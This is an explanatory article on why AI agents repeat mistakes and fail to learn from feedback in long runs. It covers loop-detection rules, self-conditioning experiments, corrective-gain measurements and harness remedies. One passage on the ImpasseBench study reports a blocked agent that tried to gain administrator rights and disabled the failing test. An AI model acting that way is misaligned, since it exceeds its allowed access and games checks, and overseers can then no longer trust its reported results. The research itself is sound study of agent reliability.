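# Repeated mistakes and failure to update from feedback in long AI agent runs

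## What repeating a mistake means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, the model outputs a request for an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and then receives the result. A task can take hundreds of steps. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and researchers have had them play video games, run simulated shops and find faults in computer systems.

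In long runs, an agent sometimes perseverates, meaning that it continues a behaviour or belief after feedback has shown it to be wrong. It may reissue a command that just returned an error, try small variations of a fix that did not work, or keep treating a file as present after a directory listing shows it is missing. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents in a programming environment where users rate the agent's work, lists infinite loops and ignored tool failures among the common misbehaviours there.

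The word "perseveration" comes from neurology, where Neisser first used it in 1895, according to *We Move or Are We Moved?*, an article on semivoluntary movements. Neuropsychologists test for it with the Wisconsin card-sorting task, in which a person must infer from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks* (Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke, 2023) defines a perseverative error as keeping the old rule after feedback indicates that the person should switch. Applied to a language model, the word describes only the behaviour and does not imply that the model fails for the same reasons as a patient.

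### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, which developers call the harness or scaffold, builds the model's input, carries out its actions and controls what information is kept for later steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, which is the text the model receives at a given step, from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model can then request a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the context, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without requesting a tool.

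The output that comes back is the observation, and the whole sequence of actions and observations in a run is the trajectory. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, traces the pattern to *ReAct* (2022), which combined written reasoning with actions, and puts it in one line:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here Cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is the action, oₜ is the observation, and ⊕ means "append". Gumaan notes that almost every harness literally appends the action and observation to the context, so after a failure the context contains the exact text of the failed action, immediately followed by the error message.

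The model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, normally stay fixed for the whole run. In Codex, each request is also stateless, so the harness resends the history every time instead of relying on the server to store it. An agent that discovers at step 12 that a folder is read-only can use that fact at step 13 only because the text is still in its context. Within-task learning, a lasting change in behaviour caused by earlier events in the same run, therefore depends on the context or on notes that the agent saves and rereads.

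The context has a maximum size, and long runs exceed it. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. Yuj, a harness that Lewis (2026) built and tested in *Same Model, Different Harness*, keeps the complete record but shows the model a reduced view. In one run, it cut a tool result from 26,684 characters to 512 in that view. An error message in the saved trajectory may therefore not be evidence that the agent ignored, because the model may no longer have been able to read it when it made its choice.

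### Three forms of perseveration

Suppose that an agent has to repair a date parser that rejects 29 February. The parser is in the project folder, at `src/dates.py`, but the tests import an older copy that somebody installed elsewhere on the machine. An invented run might go like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit the leap-year check in `src/dates.py` | File saved |
| 2 | Run the date test | Fails with "invalid date" in `/opt/lib/dates.py` |
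| 3 | Run the date test | Same failure |
| 4 | Rewrite the leap-year check in `src/dates.py` | File saved |
| 5 | Run the date test | Same failure |
| 6 | Replace the check in `src/dates.py` with a library call | File saved |
| 7 | Run the date test | Same failure |
| 8 | Print the location of the module that the test imports | `/opt/lib/dates.py` |
| 9 | Edit `src/dates.py` again, with the comment "the tests import this file" | File saved |

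Step 3 is an exact repeat, in which the same action with the same arguments returns the same observation. Steps 4 and 6 are varied retries. The code differs each time, but in both edits the agent assumes that a better check in this file will make the test pass. Step 9 shows a persistent false belief, a claim about the environment that the agent keeps acting on after observing evidence against it. "Belief" is shorthand here for something the agent writes down or takes for granted in its actions. The edit at step 1 rested on the same wrong assumption, but it was an ordinary mistake because the agent had not yet seen evidence against it. That evidence was already in the path at step 2, and it is plain by step 8. In this run, the false belief also causes the varied retries.

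Exact repeats are the easiest of these to count, since a program can compare strings, but researchers define them differently. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) flags a step if the same call returned the same observation at any earlier point in the run. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same call with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns, and reports this in 12.4% of one model's samples. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness reacts only at five identical calls in a row, and reading the next page of a long file ends the streak.

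These rules disagree about the date parser run. The *DeLoop* rule flags step 3, and it also flags steps 5 and 7 if the output is identical, because it ignores the edits in between. But any programmer would run the test after an edit, and an unchanged failure shows that the edit had no effect. The rules that require consecutive calls flag nothing in the run, and none of the rules would catch step 9. Loop rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

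Detecting varied retries requires a looser measure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* also checks for stagnant reasoning, which it identifies when two consecutive passages of the agent's written reasoning overlap by more than 75% on a standard measure of text similarity. An agent that rewords the same plan each time would fall below that threshold. To identify a persistent false belief, an evaluator has to know the true state of the environment and determine when the agent had seen enough to know it too.

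### When trying again is right

Repeating an action is sometimes reasonable. If a download failed because the connection dropped, the same command may well succeed a second later. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which collected repeated actions from agents working on websites, included a manual check that the repetition came from the agent's own invalid actions and not from a malfunction in the environment. It treated three identical actions as already beyond normal human trial and error. An agent may also repeat a call because it is waiting, for example when it checks every minute whether a build has finished. Under the *DeLoop* rule, a repeated call that returns a new observation does not count as a loop.

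In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between temporary and permanent faults. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable software-repair tasks and breaks the environment in one of several ways. Some faults are temporary, such as a call to the version-control program Git that fails once, or a sandbox (the isolated machine where the agent works) that fails twice and then recovers. Others are permanent for the agent, such as source files that only an administrator can change. For each permanent fault, the researchers defined in advance what counts as sufficient evidence of it. For example, a refused edit is sufficient only if the agent then checks who owns the file.

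Across eight models, agents facing permanent barriers had evidence that they were blocked after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34% of the runs used the full budget of 80 steps, although the agents could have stopped at any time by submitting their work as unverified. The models differed widely, and the two GPT-5.6 models tested never ran out of budget. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had evidence by step 5 that it could not write to the source folder. It kept retrying the write, tried to gain administrator rights, edited a throwaway copy of the code and disabled the failing test. Most of these steps were different attempts to get past the same barrier, so a detector that looks for identical commands would miss many of them.

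Agents also made the opposite error of giving up too early. In ten runs, agents given a tool for handing the problem to a human used it without having repaired anything, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. All ten runs failed the task. A rule against ever repeating a failed action would cause more failures of this kind.

Useful persistence is harder to distinguish from perseveration than a retry after a dropped connection is, because difficult bugs do take many failed attempts to fix. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for cutting the cost of coding agents, has a second model judge whether an agent is stuck, using criteria that offer a workable way to tell the two apart. An agent is making progress if its failures change, if it is narrowing the problem or if it is exploring new hypotheses. It is stuck if it repeats the same kind of edit, test or failure and is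 unlikely to recover by continuing. The judge is also told not to call an agent stuck if there is any sign of progress. By that standard, the edit at step 4 of the date-parser run was defensible, since the first version of the check could have been wrong. The edit at step 6 is harder to defend, because the error had not changed at all.

### Loops that the program causes

Some agents get stuck in loops because of ordinary program code. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an infinite agentic loop as a path in an agent's code that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. In one project they describe, a function keeps calling the model as long as the model responds by requesting a web search. Each pass adds the exchange to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model. The code sets no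 limit on passes or time, so only the model's output can end the loop.

Hou and colleagues wrote a static-analysis tool, which examines source code without running it, to find such cases in 6,549 public agent projects. The tool reported 74 suspected loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (under 1% of the total). A further check found seven loops that the tool had missed. The largest groups among the confirmed loops were retries without a cap (17), repeated tool calls without a cap (16) and conversations between several agents without a limit on turns (14). These figures describe what the code permits, not how often any of these programs got stuck in a loop in practice.

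Hou and colleagues exclude cases where an agent merely makes no progress, because these can't be inferred from source code. Gumaan also separates their loops, which come from the program, from the repetition he studies, which comes from the model's choices. A step limit fixes the program's fault but doesn't change the model's choices. Every ImpasseBench run had such a limit, and the agents still persisted within it. The two faults can still combine, because an agent that keeps requesting the same search can keep an unbounded loop running forever.

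### Three explanations and what each predicts

When the loop has a proper exit and the agent perseverates anyway, there are three main candidates for the cause.

One possible explanation is that the agent cannot learn within the task. The evidence reaches the model but doesn't change its behavior for more than a step or two. If this is right, the agent should keep repeating itself even when the relevant observation is demonstrably in its context and somebody has told it that it is stuck. The agent may change the command but keep the idea behind it, so a test has to count varied retries as well as exact ones. Repeats that happen after the harness has deleted the evidence can neither support nor refute this explanation.

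A more hopeful explanation is weak self-monitoring. On this account the agent could find another approach but does not notice that it needs one, so an alert from outside should be enough. ImpasseBench offers a partial test. Chen and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a harness with a monitor that recognised patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. The monitor then inserted a short reminder to review what work remained possible, along with a partly completed help request. The share of blocked runs in which the agent called for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, which still left more than half without a call. Because the agent was also given a partly completed request, the increase may not be due to the alert alone. This model also seldom ran to the end of its budget and tended instead to stop and submit unverified work, so the result is better evidence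 about recognising a dead end than about breaking a loop.

The remaining possibility is that the harness causes the repetition, by deleting the record of a failed attempt or presenting it badly. If so, the same model on the same task should stop repeating itself when its records change. Lewis shows how much the harness as a whole can affect performance. Yuj's modified configuration shortened old tool results, responded to repeated failures and corrected a few predictable command problems. With a small context window, it raised the number of software-repair tasks that one unchanged model fully solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. But the ordinary configuration stopped when the window was full, so much of the gain may come from having room to continue. With a large window, the two configurations scored about the same. Lewis also tested the changes together, without measuring the effect of the response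 to repeated failures separately.

The explanations call for different repairs. As Gumaan argues, if the model does not understand an error message, the remedy is a better model or a clearer message. If the harm comes from how the record is laid out, rewording the message will not help, and somebody has to change the record.

The causes can combine. In the date parser example, suppose the harness shortens the output of step 2 and cuts out the file path, which is a fault in the harness. The agent then sees three identical failures and does not check why its edits have no effect, which is a failure of self-monitoring. When an alert arrives, the agent writes a fourth version of the leap-year check, so it has not learned from the failures either. Restoring the path might have prevented the whole sequence, or the agent might have overlooked it anyway. One weakness can also worsen another. An agent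 that is slow to notice a failure fills its context with more failed commands, and language models tend to copy text that is already there.

The environment can also contribute to repeated mistakes. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes a language model that tries to open a mechanical lockbox by moving its joints. A failed move leaves the box unchanged, so the next observation is identical to the last and contains nothing to prompt a different move. The model looped less when observations were noisier. A harness could tell the model how many times a move has failed, but whether the model would then try something else is again a question about learning.

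This overlap makes experiments hard to interpret. An alert adds text to the context, so an alert that works is evidence of both weak self-monitoring and poor records. A harness can refuse to run repeated calls, but the model may keep proposing them. When Chen, Singh and colleagues tried such a block on Qwen3-8B, a small model, in 71.3% of tasks it still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the block. To separate the explanations, researchers need to hold the model and task constant, confirm what was in the context when the model repeated the mistake, and change one thing at a time.

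## The running-sum experiment: do past errors cause new ones?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in a model's context make further mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. They ran a controlled experiment in which they edited the record of the model's earlier replies, using a task so simple that the model didn't have to plan or find anything out.

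At the start, the model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn gives it one or more of these words, and it has to add their values to a running total and reply with the result. In the paper's example, the first turn gives "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the reply should be 57. The second gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), so the next reply should be −39. The dictionary stays in the context and the words arrive in a fixed order, so the model never has to recall a fact or choose what to do next.

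The researchers scored the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs that contain no mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures whether the model added the right amount to its previous total on a given turn, even if that total was already wrong. A model that makes a mistake at turn 20 and adds correctly afterwards has failed the task, but its turn accuracy is perfect from turn 21. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

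### What a constant error rate would predict

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the model never repairs an error. Its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon length H, the number of steps the model can complete at that success rate:

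H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, a model that is right on 99% of steps has a horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the horizon is about 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Requiring success in 80% of runs instead of 50% shortens the 99% model's horizon to about 22 steps.

Sinha and colleagues compared this baseline, in which errors happen purely by chance, with results from Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of freely downloadable models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but Qwen3-32B's first-turn accuracy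 was well above that.

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. The models could look up values or add pairs of numbers almost without error over long runs, so the individual operations did not cause the decline. Accuracy fell slowly when the models had to add a supplied number to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look up the number.

### Rewriting the model's history

In an ordinary run, the context gets longer and collects errors at the same time, so either could explain a fall in accuracy. Language models tend to do worse on long inputs, whatever the content. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier reply is correct, any drop in accuracy from the first turn comes from the length of the context.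 Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises comes from the errors, because the length stays the same.

Both effects appeared, but only one went away in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. They still got worse as the share of planted errors rose, and the researchers report that this self-conditioning increased with model size. Larger models still lasted many more turns in ordinary runs, presumably because they made fewer mistakes to begin with.

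The proposed explanation is that a history full of wrong totals acts as a set of examples for the model to follow. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, which is why a few worked examples in a prompt can show it how to do a task. After many wrong totals, the likely continuation is another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including this one. The same tendency could lead an agent to repeat a failed command that is still in its transcript.

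The experiment shows that the record can cause errors in an unchanged model. It is less informative about feedback, because nobody tells the model that a total is wrong. The model could recompute the sum, since the dictionary and all the earlier words are in the context, but nothing like an error message prompts it to.

### Why the thinking models were immune

Thinking models, which developers train to write out reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models had the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

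Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training with reinforcement learning rewards the models for correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. The models may also work out each turn afresh, because the harness removes the reasoning from previous turns and leaves only the answers. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to those answers.

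Ordinary Gemma 3 models still got worse as the share of planted errors rose, even when asked to reason step by step. However, these models stopped reasoning if their earlier reasoning was missing from the history, so the researchers had to leave it in and write faulty reasoning to match the planted errors. The Gemma 3 models therefore differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in both their training and the contents of their histories, and the experiment can't show which difference protected the Qwen3 models.

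A model that never consults its earlier answers can't be misled by them, but this protection is limited because the model also can't learn from them. That is fine for a running sum, where the model can recompute the total from the words and the dictionary, but an agent repairing software has to know what it has already tried.

The researchers also tested two simpler remedies. The first was a prompt telling the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the checking filled their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. This complicates the self-monitoring explanation, because it suggests that telling a model to look for errors helps only if the model can check its work reliably.

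The second remedy was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer as the window got smaller. Part of that gain may come from the shorter context, since a small window removes text as well as errors. The method also depends on the fact that, in this task, the latest total includes everything that came before. In the date-parser example, such a window could drop the file path at step 2.

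### When the same question comes back

Every turn of the running-sum task brings a new word, so an old answer is rarely a plausible reply, but an agent that has failed usually faces the same problem again. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that situation in *Pigeonholing*. The title is their term for how a bad context narrows a model's answers and leads it to repeat mistakes.

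In one version of their test, the conversation shows the model giving a wrong answer, and the user then asks the same question again without comment. In another, the user suggests a wrong answer. The planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake on that problem. The maths test had 43 problems about the geometry of shapes, and the models scored as follows:

| Model | No planted error | Two earlier wrong answers | Wrong suggestion from the user |
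|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

The paper's main results are average drops of 38% in maths and 40% in coding. These are relative losses, averaged over the three models and both kinds of error, and the individual results vary widely. After two wrong answers of its own, GPT-4.1 lost almost two-thirds of its maths score, while Sonnet 4.6 lost about 6%. For the coding test, the researchers gave each model 50 problems that it had failed on its first attempt, so the 40% drop applies to problems the models already found hard.

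Nam and colleagues measured how often seven small open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, copied a planted mistake on graduate-level science questions with four options each. After two planted wrong answers, between 45% and 87% of a model's mistakes were the same wrong option it had just seen. After ten, 75% to 99% were. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would match the planted answer about a third of the time. The paper doesn't report this count for the three larger models, so we can't tell from it how much of their loss came from copying.

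Correct answers can narrow a model's choices too. In a separate test, the researchers showed models a working solution to a programming problem as if the models had written it in earlier turns. On three of the five problems, Sonnet 4.6 then produced that exact solution in all 50 attempts. This is harmless if the solution works, but an agent whose approach has failed needs to find a different one while the old one is still in its context.

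Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model, yet its score fell from 65% to 38%, which seems to contradict the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning. But the two experiments had very different settings. Nam and colleagues limited Gemini's reasoning to 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), while the Qwen3 thinking models in the running-sum test could use up to 32,000. Gemini also missed about a third of the geometry problems even with a clean context. If it ran out of tokens while reasoning about a hard problem, it could easily have fallen back on an answer already in the conversation, especially since the question was the same.

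Nam and colleagues do not report testing Gemini with a larger limit, so it is unclear whether the short reasoning or the repeated question caused the drop. The Sonnet 4.6 result does not settle this, because they do not give its thinking setting. The Qwen3 models' immunity is good evidence about running sums, but the Gemini result is a reason not to assume that every thinking model is immune on every task.

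Nam and colleagues then tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They rewarded three small open models for answering questions correctly despite wrong answers planted in the context. Compared with the same training without planted errors, this raised accuracy in misleading contexts by 43% when the errors appeared as the model's own earlier answers and by 60% when they came from the user. The gains were uneven. With three earlier mistakes in the context, Gemma 2 2B went from 0% to 57% on a test about people's motives, while Qwen3-4B did not improve on average in logical reasoning.

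This training did not reliably make the models better at correcting their own answers. Nam and colleagues point out that a model can learn to keep its normal ability despite a misleading context and still be unable to solve a problem it originally got wrong. Learning within a task requires more than resisting bad examples, because the agent has to do better on a later attempt than it could on the first.

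### An old error carried forward

An error in the context can also do damage without causing new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. The model processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time, and each reply had to include a counter that went up by one. Without intervention, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps.

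Serval then changed one past reply so that its counter was too high by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and had not corrected it 20 steps later. The running-sum experiment's turn-accuracy measure would count all these later replies as correct, because each adds one to the previous value. The error's persistence is not very surprising, since the instructions were to carry the value forward. Still, the model could in principle have found the mistake by counting the records in its context.

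When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. In a related test, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, which made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. It failed in no runs when the exact count was added before each message, and in 19 when neutral filler of the same length replaced the count. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again.

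These results support the view that what a harness puts in the context can cause or prevent errors in the same model. But the reminders came from a program that already knew the right count, and a real harness often has no such source. Adding text that looks helpful can also make performance worse. In the ledger task, when Serval repeated the rules before every record, the model made a mistake in spotting duplicates within the first 25 steps of every run.

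The ledger experiment also suggests that errors can become more frequent without self-conditioning. In the basic runs, mistakes in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to about 1.1% in the second. Some of the late records were harder because they repeated codes from much further back. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, although this check is based on only five late errors on each of two machines.

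### Do agents fail faster as a task goes on?

Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in more realistic work. They searched failed runs, already annotated by other researchers, for cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. One WebShop run shows a varied retry, in which the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

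These percentages show a resemblance but don't establish a cause, because nobody edited the agents' histories to test whether they would have done better with clean ones. Some of the problems counted, such as an inefficient plan, could also have other causes.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Accumulated errors from earlier steps were one of its seven types of failure, but planning mistakes and memory failures came to dominate as the tasks got longer. A language model labelled the failures, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs. A run can have several labels, so what later looks like accumulated error may have started with a constraint the agent forgot early on.

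The strongest evidence against a simple story of errors breeding errors comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a curve for each agent's chance of success at different task lengths. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with models from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. One of these was the Weibull model:

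S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

Here S(t) is the chance of reaching time t without failing, λ sets the average failure rate, and κ determines how that rate changes over time. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, as in the horizon formula for the running sum. If κ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer an agent has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

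Toby Ord, who had earlier proposed a constant failure rate for AI agents, dropped that hypothesis after seeing Hamilton's analysis. He now thinks the rate probably declines as a task goes on. With a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks should succeed on 71% of half-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. With a declining rate, using a κ of 0.6 chosen only for illustration, it would do worse on the half-hour tasks (63%) and better on the two-hour tasks (35%).

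If self-conditioning controlled the outcome of these tasks, we would expect the rate to rise. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by a writer who has worked with METR, also reports that it falls. The writer suspects that simple versions of the self-conditioning hypothesis will fail, but allows that a more sophisticated version might explain part of the difficulty.

The findings may be compatible, because they measure different things. METR's curve measures task length by the time a human needs and compares different tasks, so it does not track an agent's error rate from step to step within one run. METR has separately sorted failed runs by type of failure, but the curve depends only on whether each run succeeded. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats task length as a difficulty rating, much like a chess player's rating. It reports that this explains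 the data about as well as a constant failure rate does, without assuming any failure rate per minute.

A falling failure rate can also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of an agent's runs are on hard tasks and have a 20% chance of failing in each hour, while the other half are on easy tasks and have a 2% chance. In the first hour, 11% of all runs fail. By the eleventh hour, most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed, so only about 4% of the remaining runs fail, even though no single run has become safer. The overall rate could fall even if the failure rate within each run were slowly rising.

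A software agent can also recover from a mistake by seeing a test fail and fixing the code, whereas one wrong total is enough to fail the running-sum task. METR scores only the result, so mistakes could become more frequent during a run without making the agent more likely to fail. Many of the recent agents in METR's data are also thinking models, the kind that showed no self-conditioning in the running-sum test. To find out whether past errors harm such agents in real work, researchers would have to stop one partway through a task, change how its failures appear in the context, and see whether it then behaves differently.

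## The failed tool call that stays in the transcript

Unlike the model in the running-sum experiment, an agent whose tool call fails gets a signal that it was wrong, because the error message goes into the context along with the call. Gumaan tested whether this record helps six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) avoid the same mistake. In all six, the record of a failed call made the model more likely to repeat it.

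### Corrective gain

Gumaan compared the probability that a model gives to one particular call at two moments, just before the attempt and just after the harness has recorded the failure. The difference is the corrective gain:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here, a is the failed action, C is the context before the attempt, o is the error message, and ⊕ again means "append". G is positive if the record works as intended and makes the failed action less likely, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

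The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, n, which acknowledges the call without reporting how it went. This splits the change into a copying term and a meaning term:

copying = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, n)) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o)) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, n))

The copying term measures the effect of simply having the call in the context. The meaning term measures what the error message adds, and the two terms sum to −G. A model that uses error messages well should have a strongly negative meaning term.

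The models took no actions at this stage. Gumaan broke correct calls by fixed rules so that every model was tested on the same mistakes. One rule dropped a required argument, another changed `find_contact` to `find_contacts`, and a third wrote a date as "September 19, 2026" where the tool expected 2026-09-19. The calls came from a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. A second test, on three of the six models, used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The failed action in that test was a whole function with one deliberate bug, and Python generated the error message.

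### What the record did to the small models

On tool calls, the corrective gain averaged −1.03 nats per token, and it was about the same for program repair. Nats use the natural logarithm, so this corresponds to a token becoming e^1.03, or about 2.8, times as likely after the failure. A token that had a 10% chance before the attempt would have a 28% chance afterward.

The factors multiply over a whole call, so the average of −17.38 nats per call makes the full text about 35 million times as likely. An increase this large is possible because any exact string is very unlikely to begin with. For example, a call that started with a one-in-a-billion chance would end up at about 3.5%.

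Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives: the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, up from 0% before the failure. The rate was 43% for the smallest model but 0% for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

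The copying term accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls, about 14.5 of the 17.4 nats. The meaning term should have had the opposite effect, but it added another 2.8 nats, perhaps because the error messages named the tool and the faulty argument again. In program repair, Python's error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large as this effect.

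A longer error message that named the argument the model should have used had no measurable effect on the chance of a repeat. Quoting the failed call in the message, as Python's error reports often do, raised that chance by 0.71 nats, and a second identical failure raised it by 3.33 nats.

Greedy decoding never produced the broken calls beforehand, whereas an agent in a real loop chose its failed call itself. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested both situations with eight small models on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. Once the record showed them failing, moves that a model would not have played became more likely, and greedy decoding then produced 22% of them. Moves that the model had been about to play became less likely, but it still repeated 38% of them.

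The record seems to help with an agent's own mistakes, though not enough. The games also weaken the claim that the backfire is general. It appeared for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost, and only four of the eight models showed it clearly. Llama-3.2-1B had a negative gain on tool calls but a positive gain in the games.

### Four ways to change the record

To see whether a different record would stop the repetition, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. Only the harness varied:

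| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Bans the failed text at the decoder | 42% | 8% | 12% |
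| Uses both the description and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The description names the tool and the kind of error, such as an unrecognised argument name, but leaves out the call. Using it in the earlier probability test removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well in that test, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the wording of the diagnosis. In the free runs, the description halved the share of repeats, but with only 24 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

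The ban applies while the model is writing. If the model has produced all but the last token of a call that already failed, the software forbids that last token. Forbidding the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which usually starts the same way. The block that Chen, Singh and colleagues tried refuses a repeated call only after the model has written it.

The ban reduced exact repeats more than the description did, but the agent solved no more tasks than before. One run shows why. The agent had to save a converted distance to a file and passed the content as `str(54.6806)`, which the tool could not accept. It made this call five times in a row with the ordinary harness. Under the ban, it kept the faulty content but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the retry was no longer an exact repeat.

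The same run is also evidence that copying doesn't fully explain the repeated mistake. After the harness replaced the failed call with a description, the agent had no text of the call to copy, but it still wrote the same call five times. It must have worked out the same wrong call from the task each time.

The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition, but the agent solved more tasks with it than with any other harness. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. In 18% of its actions, this model wrote ordinary prose where the harness needed a tool call, which was a more common problem than repetition.

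Deleting the failed attempt did worst because it restores the exact context that led to the failure, and under greedy decoding the same context always produces the same output. The agent then repeats the mistake until it runs out of steps. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, and that the change must be something other than the failed action itself.

The table also limits the claim that feedback backfires. For this agent, keeping the failed call and its error in the transcript worked less well than a description but far better than keeping no record. When the harness kept both, 31% of failed calls were repeats, compared with 80% when it removed both.

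### The case for a clean context

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends the remedy that did worst in Gumaan's test: clear the context before every retry. The argument rests on a mathematical model of context contamination. A task has T steps, and all of them must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability, ε₁, on any attempt made with an earlier failure still in the context. A first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ, and a contaminated one with the lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of success within K attempts is:

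with failures kept: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

with a cleared context: 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ

Clearing the context is always the better choice in this model, but only because the model assumes that old failures raise the error rate and that each clean attempt is independent. The second assumption fails for Gumaan's agent, because its clean retry was a copy of the first attempt. Most agents choose their words with some randomness, so a clean retry can turn out differently, and Gumaan limits the finding to agents with little or no randomness.

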